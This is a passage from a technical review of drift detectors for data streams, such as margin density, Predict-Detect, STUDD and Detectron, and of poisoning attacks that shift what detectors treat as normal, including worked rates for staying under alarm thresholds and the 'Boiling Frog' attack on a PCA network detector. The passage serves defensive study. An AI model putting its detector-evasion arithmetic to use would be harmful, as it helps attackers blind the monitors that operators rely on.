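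The ensembles did badly. With decision trees, both the mean and the standard deviation of the reference density were zero, so a single example inside the margin triggered an alarm. Andre suspects that the trees had overfitted and that the data had too few independent features to make them disagree. Ensembles of nearest-neighbour classifiers generally either missed the drift or gave false alarms. These results are a reason to doubt that MD3 works with every classifier.

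Andre also tried three real datasets with several drifts. On the weather and electricity data, the SVM versions flagged at least 93% of the drift-free batches. On flight delays, they flagged nothing. Andre concluded that margin density is useful for detecting a first drift but unreliable for later ones. After the first drift, the old margin may lie in an arbitrary part of the new data, so the number of examples inside it may be unrelated to accuracy. MD3 avoids this by retraining, so the method needs labels.

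Small batches may explain many of the false alarms, though. Andre estimated normal variation from five parts of the training data, each with about 1,200 weather records, but tested batches of 30 in the monthly version. If the parts differed only by chance, random variation would push about three quarters of these batches past the threshold. For the electricity data, with parts of about 3,000 records and batches of 365, it would push about half past the threshold. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the failure came from an outdated margin. Andre also defined drift loosely, counting any batch with an accuracy more than one standard deviation below the mean, which would include about 16% of normal batches by chance.

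### A-distance

Margin density treats the margin as the only region that matters. Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, describe a more general approach, in which the operator chooses a family 𝒜 of regions to watch. The *A-distance* between two distributions P and P′ is

2 × max |P(A) − P′(A)|

where the maximum is over all regions A in the family, strictly a supremum if there are infinitely many. For single numbers, the family could contain every range of the form "below x". The A-distance is then twice the largest gap that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures. If the family contained only the classifier's margin, it would be twice the change in margin density.

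A larger family of regions catches more kinds of change but is also more likely to show a difference by chance. Kifer and colleagues show that the family must be limited, because a distance that considered every possible region would treat two distributions as far apart even if they differed only in the ninth decimal place of their values. If the family is not too complex, the amount of data needed for reliable detection does not depend on the number of possible values.

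Their detector keeps its reference window fixed and runs several pairs of windows of different lengths at once, to catch both sudden and slow changes. Another version of their measure accounts for relative change, so a region's drop from 10% to zero counts for more than a drop from 50% to 40%. This version should help detect poisoning in a rare region.

Dredze, Oates and Piatko (2010), in *We're Not in Kansas Anymore*, combined the A-distance with a classifier's margin values to detect when a text classifier starts to receive a different kind of text. UMBC ebiquity's *Detecting Domain Shift*, a talk abstract on this work, gives the example of a film review classifier that begins to receive book reviews too. The method uses how far examples lie from the boundary, instead of counting only those inside the margin. If 10% of all messages move from an SVM score of 4 to a score of 2, margin density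 does not change, because they all remain outside the margin. The A-distance is at least 0.2 if the range from 1 to 3 is one of the intervals it compares and was empty before.

### Tests on all the confidence scores

Other detectors compare the whole distribution of a classifier's confidence scores. Sethi and Kantardzic report that Dries and Rückert applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and two other standard tests to these scores. Sethi and Kantardzic also describe Confidence Distribution Batch Detection, which measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the scores of a reference batch and a new one.

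These tests can detect a shift among confident predictions that margin density misses, but they can also react to changes that don't affect accuracy. In Cloudera's experiment, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the scores gave an alarm in all 13 windows, including those after the system had adapted to the latest change. With two windows of 35,000 scores each, a maximum gap of only about 0.01 between the cumulative distributions is significant at the 5% level. The test was therefore probably detecting real but very small differences, as well as differences between the classifier's scores on its own training period and on new data.

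Like margin density, these tests miss a change in P(Y|X) alone. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), such a change can leave a model confident in predictions that are now wrong. Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) write in *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* that uncertainty estimates may also be unreliable when a model keeps adapting to the stream. If a mail filter retrains every week, its scores may change because of the new weights rather than the new mail. The operator can distinguish the two by also scoring the mail with an unchanged older model.

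### The Prediction Uncertainty Index

With labels, a detector can also tell whether the classifier's confidence was justified. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, define the *Prediction Uncertainty Index* of an example as

u = 1 − the probability the classifier gave to the true class

If the filter gives a spam message a 90% chance of being spam, u is 0.1. If that falls to 60%, u rises to 0.4, although the prediction is still correct and the error rate has not changed. The index can therefore show drift before mistakes increase, but it needs the true label of every example. It is closer to an error-rate detector such as DDM than to MD3.

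Their detector, PUDD, receives labelled data in chunks and tries every point at which the recent chunks can be divided into old and new. For each split, it groups the correct predictions by their value of u and puts all the wrong ones in a separate group. A chi-squared test compares the sizes of the groups before and after the split, and PUDD raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is below a threshold. Lu and colleagues do not correct for the number of splits, so the chance of a false alarm is higher than the threshold.

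They prove that two windows with identical histograms of this kind have the same error rate, because the histogram has a separate group for mistakes. Two windows with the same error rate can still have different histograms. For example, both can have a 50% error rate while the correct predictions have a u below 0.1 in one and between 0.1 and 0.2 in the other.

From this, Lu and colleagues conclude that error-rate detectors will also miss any drift that the index misses. That does not follow when data is limited, because a test for many kinds of change needs stronger evidence of any one of them. Suppose the error rate changes but the confidence of the correct predictions does not. With five groups of correct predictions and a false-alarm rate of 0.001, the test would need about 50% more data than one that compared only the error rates.

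Lu and colleagues compared PUDD with seven older detectors, using three types of classifier on streams that included flight delays, electricity prices and artificial data. PUDD gave the best accuracy in 17 of 24 cases when the classifier trained continuously, and in 15 of 24 when it trained only at the start and after alarms. On electricity prices, for example, a continuously trained neural network reached 74.9% with PUDD and 72.3% with the best older detector. In a separate comparison with five newer methods, PUDD came first in seven of eight cases.

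These counts favour PUDD because they include three versions of it with different thresholds. The best single version came first in eight of the 24 cases with continuous training. Accuracy doesn't show how early the alarms came or how many were false, which matters for a method intended to detect drift early. The main artificial streams changed suddenly every ten chunks, so they did not test slow drift. The comparison also left out MD3.

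## Detecting drift from disagreement between two models

An attacker who has studied how a classifier responds can send inputs that it misclassifies with confidence, so margin density stays flat while accuracy drops. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) raised this objection to their own detector, MD3, in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*. The attack starts as evasion but also poisons the training data if the classifier later trains on those inputs.

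Sethi and Kantardzic's Predict-Detect system withholds some input features from the classifier that outsiders can observe. A second, hidden classifier uses those features, and the system monitors how often the two disagree.

### Why withholding information helps

Sethi and Kantardzic explain the idea with two binary features. Legitimate examples are (1, 1) and malicious ones are (0, 0). If the classifier uses both features, an attacker can learn from its responses that both matter, and send (1, 1). That input is identical to a legitimate one, so a detector that looks only at these features can't flag it, and retraining on those features can't separate the two classes.

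Now suppose the classifier uses only the first feature. It accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1), so an attacker can't learn about the second feature from its responses. If the attacker sends (1, 0), a hidden classifier trained on the second feature labels it malicious, and the defender can detect the attack from the disagreement.

The drawback is that the public classifier becomes easier to fool. A classifier that requires both features accepts one of the four possible inputs, while one that requires only the first accepts two. With ten such features, a random input would pass a classifier that checks all ten about once in 1,000 tries, but one that checks five about once in 32. But an input that passes the public classifier by luck has only a 1 in 32 chance of also satisfying a hidden classifier that checks the other five.

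*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar trade-off in simulated attacks. On one dataset of mouse movements, used to distinguish people from bots, a strict classifier that accepted only inputs close to the legitimate training data let through 88% of attack examples, compared with 99% for an ordinary two-class classifier. But 23% of the examples aimed at the strict classifier resembled legitimate training data, compared with 1% of those aimed at the ordinary one.

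Hiding half the features from an ordinary classifier made it hardly any easier to fool, because at least 98% of attack examples already fooled the full version. The main drawback was that accuracy on normal data fell by 2.0 to 4.6 percentage points on three of the five datasets. It did not change on the other two.

### How Predict-Detect works

The operator ranks the features by how well they separate the two classes in the training data. Sethi and Kantardzic use the F-value from analysis of variance, which compares the difference between the class averages with the variation within each class. The operator then puts the odd-ranked features in the public set and the even-ranked ones in the hidden set, because a random split could leave one set with most of the informative features. Some systems have a natural split, such as between face and fingerprint data in an identity check.

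Next, the operator trains one classifier on each set of features. Both classifiers take complete inputs, but the operator replaces the other set's features with a constant in each classifier's training data, so the classifier learns to ignore them. Outsiders see only the public classifier's predictions.

The system then works like MD3, except that an example counts as 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they match. The moving average M gives each new example a weight of 1/N, and the system raises an alarm when M is more than θ standard deviations from its normal level.

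If newly obtained labels confirm that the public classifier has become less accurate, the system retrains both classifiers. It can keep the same feature split, which protects the hidden features, or rank the features again and redistribute them between the classifiers, which accounts for changes in how informative each feature is.

Suppose the two classifiers normally disagree on 5% of mail, N is 500 and θ is 3. If the reference standard deviation matches the moving average's random variation, the alarm goes off when M passes about 7.1%. If the public classifier accepts every attack message and the hidden one rejects half, attack messages must make up about 4.6% of the mail to push M that high. If their share rises by one percentage point every 10,000 messages, the alarm goes off after about 46,500 messages, including about 1,080 from the attacker. Random variation would usually trigger the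 alarm earlier.

### Experiments with one attack and with five

Because adversarial drift depends on the classifier under attack, Sethi and Kantardzic could not use a ready-made stream. They simulated attacks on four datasets: artificial data with ten features, the mouse movements, phishing websites, and handwritten digits (0 as the legitimate class and 8 as the malicious one).

Each stream had 20,000 examples, half of them legitimate. After the first 1,000, the simulated attacker began to probe the classifier at a rate low enough to avoid alarms. From example 10,000 onward, attack examples replaced all the other malicious ones. A second experiment ran five of these cycles in a row, with each new attack aimed at the latest version of the classifier.

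The table gives accuracy in percent, first with one attack and then with five. The fully labelled detector used every label to track the error rate.

| Dataset | Never retrained | Fully labelled | MD3 | Predict-Detect, same split | Predict-Detect, new split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 74.2 / 55.1 | 95.7 / 94.8 | 74.2 / 54.9 | 85.4 / 87.7 | 93.7 / 90.5 |
| Mouse movements | 74.3 / 54.8 | 97.7 / 97.6 | 73.9 / 54.9 | 97.4 / 96.5 | 96.5 / 96.8 |
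| Phishing | 68.9 / 50.7 | 93.8 / 95.7 | 68.5 / 62.4 | 90.1 / 93.1 | 91.3 / 94.7 |
| Digits | 71.9 / 52.9 | 95.6 / 95.0 | 71.7 / 73.0 | 91.8 / 91.5 | 92.9 / 93.5 |

MD3 missed all four single attacks and raised four alarms for the 20 repeated attacks. Predict-Detect with a new split raised 20 alarms for the same 20 attacks and used labels for 5% of each stream. With five attacks, its accuracy averaged 1.9 points below the fully labelled detector's. When Predict-Detect kept the same split, it raised 24 alarms, used 5% to 7% of the labels and was 3.6 points less accurate than the fully labelled detector.

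MD3's failure is unsurprising, because the simulation removed attack examples that were likely to fall inside the margin. The results show that the objection is valid, but not how often real attackers could avoid the margin. The comparison also left out detectors based on input density, such as HDDDM, which might have caught these attacks because the inputs changed. Every attack started at full strength and made up half the stream, so the experiments do not show how Predict-Detect handles an attack that grows slowly.

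Disagreement between the classifiers can help identify which examples to label, as well as when drift occurs. In a further experiment on the artificial data, malicious examples made up only 5% of the stream. The researchers lowered θ to 1.5 and obtained labels for 25 of the 500 examples that followed an alarm. Only about one of the 25 was malicious when they chose at random, compared with about 12 when they took up to half from the examples on which the classifiers disagreed. This change raised the F1 score from 0.66 to 0.84.

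### What the hidden model needs

Predict-Detect needs enough informative features to train two accurate classifiers. Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on five security datasets, two of which were spam. The weaker of the two classifiers was 0.1 to 4.2 percentage points less accurate than one trained on all the features. The largest drop was on the phishing data, from 96.3% to 92.1%. Each spam dataset had 499 features, enough to train ten separate classifiers whose accuracy was within ten percentage points of that of the classifier trained on all the features.

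The hidden set can be smaller than the public one, but not too small. With only 10% of the features hidden, a single attack triggered two alarms on the phishing data and three on the digits. Sethi and Kantardzic recommend hiding 25% to 50% of the features.

The two feature sets may both give good accuracy and still be dependent on each other. If an attacker's change to a public feature also changes a related hidden one, it may fool both classifiers. Assigning ranked features alternately to the two sets can make this worse. For example, a message's number of links and its number of linked websites may be almost equally informative, which would place them next to each other in the ranking and therefore in different sets. A spammer who removes links to evade the public classifier then changes the hidden feature too. Sethi and Kantardzic acknowledge that correlated features may require a more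 careful split.

In the tests by Sethi and colleagues, attack examples fooled a classifier trained on the hidden features 32% to 67% of the time. In the spam example above, the attack would have to reach about 3.3% of the mail to trigger an alarm at the 32% rate, or 7.4% at the 67% rate. Correlation may not be the only reason for these failures, because an attacker can also get a hidden feature right by luck.

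Retraining with a new split can expose the hidden features. If each split were random, about 97% of the features would have been public at least once after five rounds. An attacker could then combine what they learned in each round. Sethi and Kantardzic knew of no documented attack of this kind, but they advise keeping the same split for as long as accuracy allows. Their experiment could not measure this risk because the simulated attacker started over each round.

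The design also assumes that attackers learn mainly from the public classifier's responses. But spammers also receive legitimate mail, so they could copy features that the public classifier ignores. The hidden classifier does not protect against false labels, because both classifiers train on them.

### A student that imitates the deployed model

A second model can be useful even if it uses the same features as the first. *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) trains a "student" model to imitate the deployed model, called the "teacher". The operator first trains the teacher on a labelled batch, then trains the student on the same batch with the teacher's predictions in place of the labels.

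Both models then make predictions on the stream. The student's *imitation error* is 1 if its prediction differs from the teacher's and 0 otherwise, so computing it requires no true labels. STUDD feeds these errors into the Page-Hinkley test. After an alarm, the operator obtains labels for the latest batch and retrains both models.

Drift should disturb the agreement between the models, because they should usually agree on inputs similar to many training examples but may differ on unfamiliar ones. In the experiments, both models were random forests of 100 trees. A forest like this usually fits its own training data almost perfectly, so the teacher's predictions on that data would be close to the true labels. The student was therefore probably much like a second forest trained on the same labels, and the imitation error partly reflected random differences between the two.

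Cerqueira and colleagues tested STUDD on 19 streams, including electricity prices, insect recordings and bicycle rentals. They measured performance with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for a classifier that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The table gives averages over all the streams. The label shares include the first training batch and count a label twice if it appears in two retraining batches.

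| Method | Average kappa | Average label share |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 0.41 | 11% |
| STUDD | 0.47 | 21% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on predictions, neighbouring windows | 0.48 | 31% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on predictions, fixed reference | 0.49 | 37% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on features, fixed reference | 0.55 | 83% |
| Retrained after every batch | 0.56 | 98% |
| Page-Hinkley test on true errors | 0.57 | 52%, plus every label for monitoring |

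STUDD used the fewest labels of the detectors, but it also gave the smallest improvement over never retraining. On eight streams it scored higher than the model that was never retrained, and on two it scored lower. On seven others, the two had the same scores and used the same share of labels, which suggests that STUDD raised no alarm. That was harmless on a stream where the original model stayed perfect, but not on the bicycle rentals, where STUDD's kappa was 0.02. Testing the features raised kappa to 0.33 but required labelling 98% of the stream.

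On a stream of insect recordings with sudden changes, STUDD reacted a little later than the detector that used true errors, but both reached a kappa of 0.79. On data from movement sensors, STUDD had a higher kappa (0.45 versus 0.41) and raised fewer alarms.

Cerqueira and colleagues also varied how many labels the error-based detectors received and how late those labels arrived. With half the labels available, STUDD ranked last regardless of the delay. It compared better as labels became scarcer, so it makes the most sense when an operator can obtain very few labels.

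The method can also take a lot of time and memory. In a small test reported in *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023), STUDD needed more memory and far more time than either a Kolmogorov-Smirnov detector or retraining every 5,000 examples.

Like margin density, the imitation error does not detect a change in P(Y|X) if P(X) stays the same. Cerqueira and colleagues describe incremental drift as extremely difficult to detect, and the Page-Hinkley test makes detection harder because it also struggles with slow drift.

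STUDD probably offers little protection against the confidently misclassified inputs that MD3 misses. The student learns to copy the teacher, including its mistakes, so both are likely to give such an input the same wrong label. Cerqueira and colleagues did not test STUDD against attacks.

### Models trained to disagree

Other detectors look for a model that disagrees with the deployed one as much as possible. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes one called Detectron, which trains a "critic" to disagree on the new data. Detectron raises an alarm if the critic disagrees significantly more often than it would on data from the original distribution.

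The critic must still agree with the deployed model on the training data, which limits how far it can disagree on similar inputs. It can disagree more where there was little training data. In principle, the detector could therefore catch inputs that the deployed model confidently misclassifies, provided they lie far from the training data. It would be less able to catch those that closely resemble legitimate examples.

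Detectron needs the training data and has to train a model for each check. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a detector that avoids both requirements. The deployed model is a neural network whose last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each input. D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions from this range and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's usual predictions. It repeats this on samples of held-out normal data to estimate how high the rate usually gets, and raises an alarm if a new batch's rate is higher than, say, 90% of those values.

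With batches of 50 examples and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, D3M detected a harmful shift in 69% of tests on heart-disease records, 74% on everyday images and 99% on tissue slides. Detectron's rates were 82%, 83% and 96%. D3M's detection rate varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on the heart-disease data. On hospital records from later years, where the model's accuracy hardly changed, D3M gave few false alarms. All these shifts were natural or came from the way the researchers divided the data, so the tests do not measure how either detector would perform against an attacker.

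Neves and colleagues tested a disagreement-based detector on gradual drift. It splits each batch into an earlier and a later part and trains a separate copy of an ensemble on each, using the opposite of the ensemble's own predictions as labels. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then checks whether the amount of disagreement among members differs between the two copies.

On ten artificial streams, ensembles of small neural networks detected drift after an average of about 1,630 examples, compared with 3,620 for ADWIN, which needs labels. However, they raised 24 false alarms, compared with 12 for ADWIN. Ensembles of decision trees that learn from the stream did much worse. On one stream they took 3,700 examples to detect the drift, while the neural networks took 1,475. On another they were about as fast as the networks but raised 15 false alarms, compared with four. Neves and colleagues attribute this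 to the trees mostly adding branches and rarely revising old ones, so training on new labels may change their predictions too little to give a reliable signal.

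## Poisoning that shifts what the detector treats as normal

Most drift detectors compare new data with a reference. Honest data changes too, so operators often let the reference change with it. HDDDM, for example, adds each batch that causes no alarm to its reference, and other systems retrain on recent data every week. If an attacker poisons the stream slowly enough, the poison enters the reference before it causes an alarm. The detector then compares the next, slightly more poisoned batch with data that already contains poison.

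### A reference that follows the stream

Suppose a detector tracks a statistic such as margin density with two exponentially weighted moving averages. The current average gives each new example a weight of 1/500. The baseline average gives it a weight of 1/10,000, so the baseline's memory is 20 times as long. The detector raises an alarm when the two averages differ by more than 0.04.

If the statistic rises by r with each example, the current average trails the true value by about 500r and the baseline trails it by about 10,000r. Once both have settled into this pattern, the gap between them stays at

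10,000r − 500r = 9,500r

This gap exceeds 0.04 only if r is more than 0.04/9,500, or about 0.0000042. Without random variation, a slower rise never triggers an alarm, however long it lasts. A rise just below this rate moves the statistic by about 0.42 over 100,000 examples, more than ten times the difference the operator wanted to catch.

Random variation lowers the limit in practice. With a margin density of 0.10, the current average has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so a steady gap of almost 0.04 would soon cause an alarm. A rise a quarter as fast would produce a gap of only 0.01 and take 400,000 examples to move the statistic by 0.42. Random variation would still cause an occasional alarm, but an operator who investigated it would find only a small difference from the baseline.

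A longer memory makes the detector more sensitive. If the baseline had a weight of 1/100,000, the limit would fall to about 0.0000004 per example. A running total such as CUSUM could also help, because the gap during a steady rise is always in the same direction. But natural drift at the same speed produces the same gap, so both changes would also cause more alarms when nobody is tampering with the data.

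### The cost of a frozen reference

If the operator froze the baseline instead, a rise of 0.0000042 per example would trigger an alarm after about 10,000 examples, when the statistic had risen by 0.042. But a lasting change in unpoisoned data would also trigger the alarm, which would then stay on.

In the spam that Hao and colleagues studied, the machine-written share rose by an average of almost two percentage points a month between November 2022 and April 2025. A detector that compared this share with a frozen reference, using the same alarm gap of 0.04, would have raised an alarm within about three months. The alarm would then have stayed on for more than two years, during which it could not have signaled any new change.

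The operator could instead reset the reference after investigating each alarm. In the example above, a rise of 0.42 over 100,000 examples would cause about ten alarms. Each alarm gives the operator a chance to find the poison, but only if the investigation can distinguish poison from natural drift. Otherwise, each reset adds poison to the reference, just as automatic updating does.

### How much of the stream the attacker controls

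A moving reference lets an attacker avoid alarms, but they still need enough data to move the statistic. Raising margin density from 0.10 to 0.52 by adding examples inside the margin would require poison to make up 47% of the stream. An attacker who supplied 5% could raise it by at most 0.045. Averages of unbounded quantities, such as message length or traffic volume, are more vulnerable because a few extreme values can shift them a long way.

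*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes a simple detector that accepts any point within a fixed distance R of the average of past data. The detector then updates the average using the points it accepted, so an attacker can gradually shift the accepted region until it covers a point that the detector would originally have rejected.

The number of poisoned points an attacker needs depends on how quickly the detector discounts old data. Suppose the detector starts with 1,000 points and, in the worst case for the defender, every later point is poison at the edge of the accepted region, a distance R from the average. If the detector averages every point it has ever accepted, each new point has less effect than the one before, and moving the average by 5R takes about 147,000 points. If it gives each new point a fixed weight of 1/1,000, the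 same shift takes only 5,000. Discounting old data helps the detector follow legitimate drift but makes it much easier to poison.

Clean data pulls the average back toward its original position. If a tenth of the accepted points are poison and the clean ones stay around the original average, the shift can never exceed R/9. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* analyzes this type of detector mathematically for attackers with full or limited control over the traffic. Its bounds show that poisoning works well against an unprotected detector, but defenders can make it arbitrarily difficult by constraining the attacker.

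### A network detector retrained every week

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) gave an early demonstration of slow poisoning on a detector for internet backbone networks. The detector looked for unusual surges in traffic, such as those caused by denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target until it stops working.

The detector uses *principal component analysis*, or PCA, which finds the directions in which data varies most. The researchers used traffic from Abilene, an American backbone network, with measurements on 54 links every five minutes. Four directions captured most of the normal variation. The detector splits each set of measurements y, after subtracting the average, into a part that these directions explain and a remainder ya, and raises an alarm when

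‖ya‖² > Q

where Q is a threshold that depends on the permitted false-alarm rate.

In the threat model, the attacker controls traffic at one entry point and plans a denial-of-service attack along a particular route. Before the attack, they send extra traffic along that route. The detector learns that traffic there varies a lot, so it later treats part of the real attack as normal variation.

Rubinstein and colleagues first tested one week of poisoning. The detector normally missed 3.67% of attacks, but it missed 28% when the extra traffic raised the average load on the affected links by 10%. With the same increase, it missed 38% if the attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, which the researchers considered unrealistic. With 20% extra traffic, the detector was little better than chance at distinguishing attacks from normal traffic. *Evading Anomaly Detection through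 Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), an earlier summary of the work, reported that using more principal components did not help.

They then tested a slower version of the attack, which they called "Boiling Frog". The attacker increased the traffic on the affected links by a fixed percentage each week. The system retrained the detector weekly on the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything the detector had flagged.

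The detector missed 50% of attacks after three weeks with growth of 5% a week, and more than 70% with growth of 15%. Growth of 1% and 2% took many more weeks to have the same effect.

Leaving out flagged traffic did little to stop the attack. At the three slower rates, the detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic each week. At 15% growth, it rejected much more at first, but after a month it had trained on so much poison that its rejection rate had fallen to the same level.

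The slow attack may need nearly as much added traffic in total as a one-week attack. Three weeks of 5% growth compound to about 16%, while a one-week attack needed an increase of about 18% to make the detector miss half of all attacks. The main advantage for the attacker is that each week looks much like the one before.

The researchers tested slow poisoning on simulated traffic modelled on one week of Abilene data, with daily cycles, random noise and occasional surges. They had six months of real data, but it changed so much that the detector did not work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attack. They argued that steady traffic should be the easy case for PCA, so a failure there was strong evidence of a weakness. Their argument is reasonable, but the simulation cannot show how slow poisoning and natural drift would combine. Real drift might hide the attack or disrupt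 the pattern the attacker was trying to build.

Other detectors that keep training may be harder to poison. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) presents evidence of this for autoencoders trained online, so the figures for PCA may not apply to every detector that keeps training.

### Robust statistics as a defence

PCA is easy to poison because it finds directions with high variance, and variance depends on squared distances, so a few extreme measurements can have a large effect. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced variance with the median absolute deviation, the measure of spread that CADE also uses.

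The values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of 1.6 and an unscaled median absolute deviation of 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 40.5, but the median absolute deviation is still 1.

ANTIDOTE, the new detector, searches for the directions in which this robust measure is greatest. The original detector's alarm threshold assumes that the remainders follow a normal distribution, but the real ones included more extreme values. ANTIDOTE instead sets its threshold by fitting a Laplace distribution, which allows for such values, and estimates the distribution's centre and spread from medians so that poison has less influence on the threshold.

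According to Nelson, the original detector and ANTIDOTE performed about equally well on clean data. One week of poisoning that added 10% to the traffic made the original detector much worse but only slightly affected ANTIDOTE. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) report in *Integrity Attack Case Study* that ANTIDOTE also gave far fewer false alarms than the original detector when both were poisoned.

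Robust statistics limit the influence of a minority of extreme values. They offer less protection if the attacker can change most of the measurements by a small amount, because the median also moves. If all five values in the example rose by 0.1 each week, the median would too, and the spread would stay the same. A detector that retrained on those values would follow the change even if it used robust estimates.

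### Damage that appears in one update

Poisoning can also leave the monitored statistic almost unchanged until it is too late to react. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who can alter training data as it arrives and adjust the changes to the model's current state. During a slow phase, the attacker keeps the model's accuracy within its normal range while making it unusually sensitive to one later batch. The model's accuracy collapses when it trains on that batch.

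The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

| Test | Accuracy before the final batch | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| One poisoned batch, no slow phase | 83.38% | 72.07% |
| Slow phase, then one clean batch | 82.09% | 27.66% |

The final batch in the second test contained no poison, so even a perfect filter for that batch would not have prevented the collapse.

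The slow phase reduced accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. An accuracy estimate from 500 labelled examples would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so an operator could easily miss a drop that small. The final update would produce an obvious signal for detectors such as DDM, but by then the model would already be unusable. The operator could restore an earlier copy, although one saved late in the slow phase might have the same weakness.

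The attacker in this threat model is powerful. The slow phase lasted 1,000 updates, after 20,000 clean ones. If the attacker altered every example in those 1,000 updates, 4.8% of all the training data would be poisoned, but the attacker would have controlled everything the model learned from during that phase. Few people who submit data to a public service have that much control.

The largest effect also appears to come from simulated *federated learning*, in which many devices send model updates to a central server instead of sending their data. The attacker can manipulate these updates directly, within limits on their size. The effect was smaller in tests on ordinary online learning, where the attacker could make only slight changes to the images. With the larger of two limits on those changes, a poisoned final batch alone reduced accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Adding the strongest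 version of the slow phase increased the drop to 11.1 points, with accuracy falling from 80.17% to 69.08%.

### Scattered examples and false concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk divide data stream poisoning into two types. *Instance-based poisoning* consists of individual corrupted examples, with false labels or altered features. If these examples resemble an old concept, they slow the model's adaptation to a real drift. They can also add noise that the model overfits, which makes it worse at handling new data.

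*Concept-based poisoning* uses examples that together form a coherent false concept. It can make a model adapt to a change that never happened, or reinforce an old concept so that a real drift goes unnoticed. For a spam filter, false reports about unrelated messages would be instance-based poisoning, while a campaign to make one kind of advertisement look legitimate would be concept-based. Noise and outlier filters may catch some scattered examples, but they are less likely to catch a false concept because its examples resemble one another.

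Korycki and Krawczyk write that instance-based poisoning does not cause false drift alarms. That is plausible if the share of corrupted examples stays constant, because the corruption is then part of what the detector treats as normal. But a sudden burst of flipped labels raises the measured error rate, which can trigger an error-based detector.

Slow poisoning can also belong to both types. A few false reports a week look like scattered errors, but if they all concern the same kind of advertisement, they form a false concept over several months. A detector that examines 100 messages at a time might never get enough of these reports in one batch to detect the false concept.

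### A detector that discounts suspect examples

Korycki and Krawczyk designed a detector called RRBM-DD to follow genuine drift while resisting both types of poisoning. It uses a *restricted Boltzmann machine*, a small neural network with one layer for an example's features, one for its label, and a hidden layer that connects them. The network learns to reconstruct examples from the hidden layer. New examples that it reconstructs badly probably differ from those it was trained on.

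The reconstruction error of an example is

R = √(Σ(x − x̃)² + Σ(y − ỹ)²)

where x stands for the feature values and x̃ for their reconstructions. For each class, y is 1 if it is the example's label and 0 if not, and ỹ is the probability that the network gives it. Suppose the network reconstructs the features of a spam message perfectly and gives spam a probability of 0.9. The error is then 0.14. If someone flips the label and the reconstruction stays the same, the error rises to 1.27.

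The detector averages this error over batches of 25 to 100 examples and fits a straight line to the recent averages. The slope of the line gives the trend. The detector then applies a Granger causality test, which checks whether one series helps forecast another. If the trend up to one batch helps forecast the trend up to the next, the detector assumes there is no drift. If not, it raises an alarm.

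Two additions protect the network while it trains. The first is a robust version of gradient descent that reduces the influence of examples that differ greatly from the rest of their class. It uses an estimate similar to an average, but with a penalty that grows more slowly than the square of the distance, so extreme values affect it less.

The second addition puts a gate on each input. A noise model estimates which feature values are corrupted, and the gate closes for those values so they do not affect training in the usual way.

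This design may be weak against slow poisoning. The network keeps training on the stream, so it may learn each small change before the reconstruction error rises much. If the error rises steadily, each trend should help forecast the next, which the detector treats as a sign of no drift. The two protections may not help, because they target values that stand out, and slow poison may differ only slightly from recent data.

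### Tests on 12 streams

Korycki and Krawczyk tested RRBM-DD on six artificial streams and six real ones, which included physics experiments, sensor readings and network attacks. Each stream had 1 million to 9.6 million examples. They compared it with five error-based detectors, including EDDM and ECDD, and tuned all six detectors for each stream. Each detector triggered updates to the same type of decision tree.

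For instance-based poisoning, the researchers flipped the labels of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the examples, randomly chosen. For concept-based poisoning, they inserted between 10 and 100 artificial concepts of 250 examples each. They repeated the tests with labels for only 5% to 30% of the examples, choosing the labelled examples at random ten times for each percentage.

The table gives their robustness scores, averaged here over the 12 streams. Korycki and Krawczyk treat higher scores as better. Of the five older detectors, EDDM had the lowest average in every test, and WSTD, which compares recent and older errors, had the highest.

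| Poisoning | Labels available | EDDM | WSTD | RRBM-DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | All | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| False concepts | All | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Flipped labels | 5% to 30% | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| False concepts | 5% to 30% | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

RRBM-DD had the highest score on every stream in all four tests. Its advantage over WSTD was larger for false concepts than for flipped labels, and fewer labels reduced its scores by less than 0.1 on average. It still needs some labels because the label is part of what the network reconstructs.

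Korycki and Krawczyk also tested the two protections separately, averaging the results over fully and sparsely labelled streams. The robust gradient helped more against flipped labels, raising the average score from 0.58 with no protection to 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the gates. The gates helped more against false concepts, raising the score from 0.35 to 0.60, compared with 0.48 for the robust gradient. Using both protections gave 0.76 against flipped labels and 0.70 against false concepts. Korycki and Krawczyk attribute the gates' success against false concepts to the noise model, which can represent a whole distribution of corrupted data instead of single examples.

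### Problems with the robustness scores

It is not clear what these scores measure. Korycki and Krawczyk call them *Relative Loss of Robustness* and define the score at one level of poisoning as

(M0 − M) / M0

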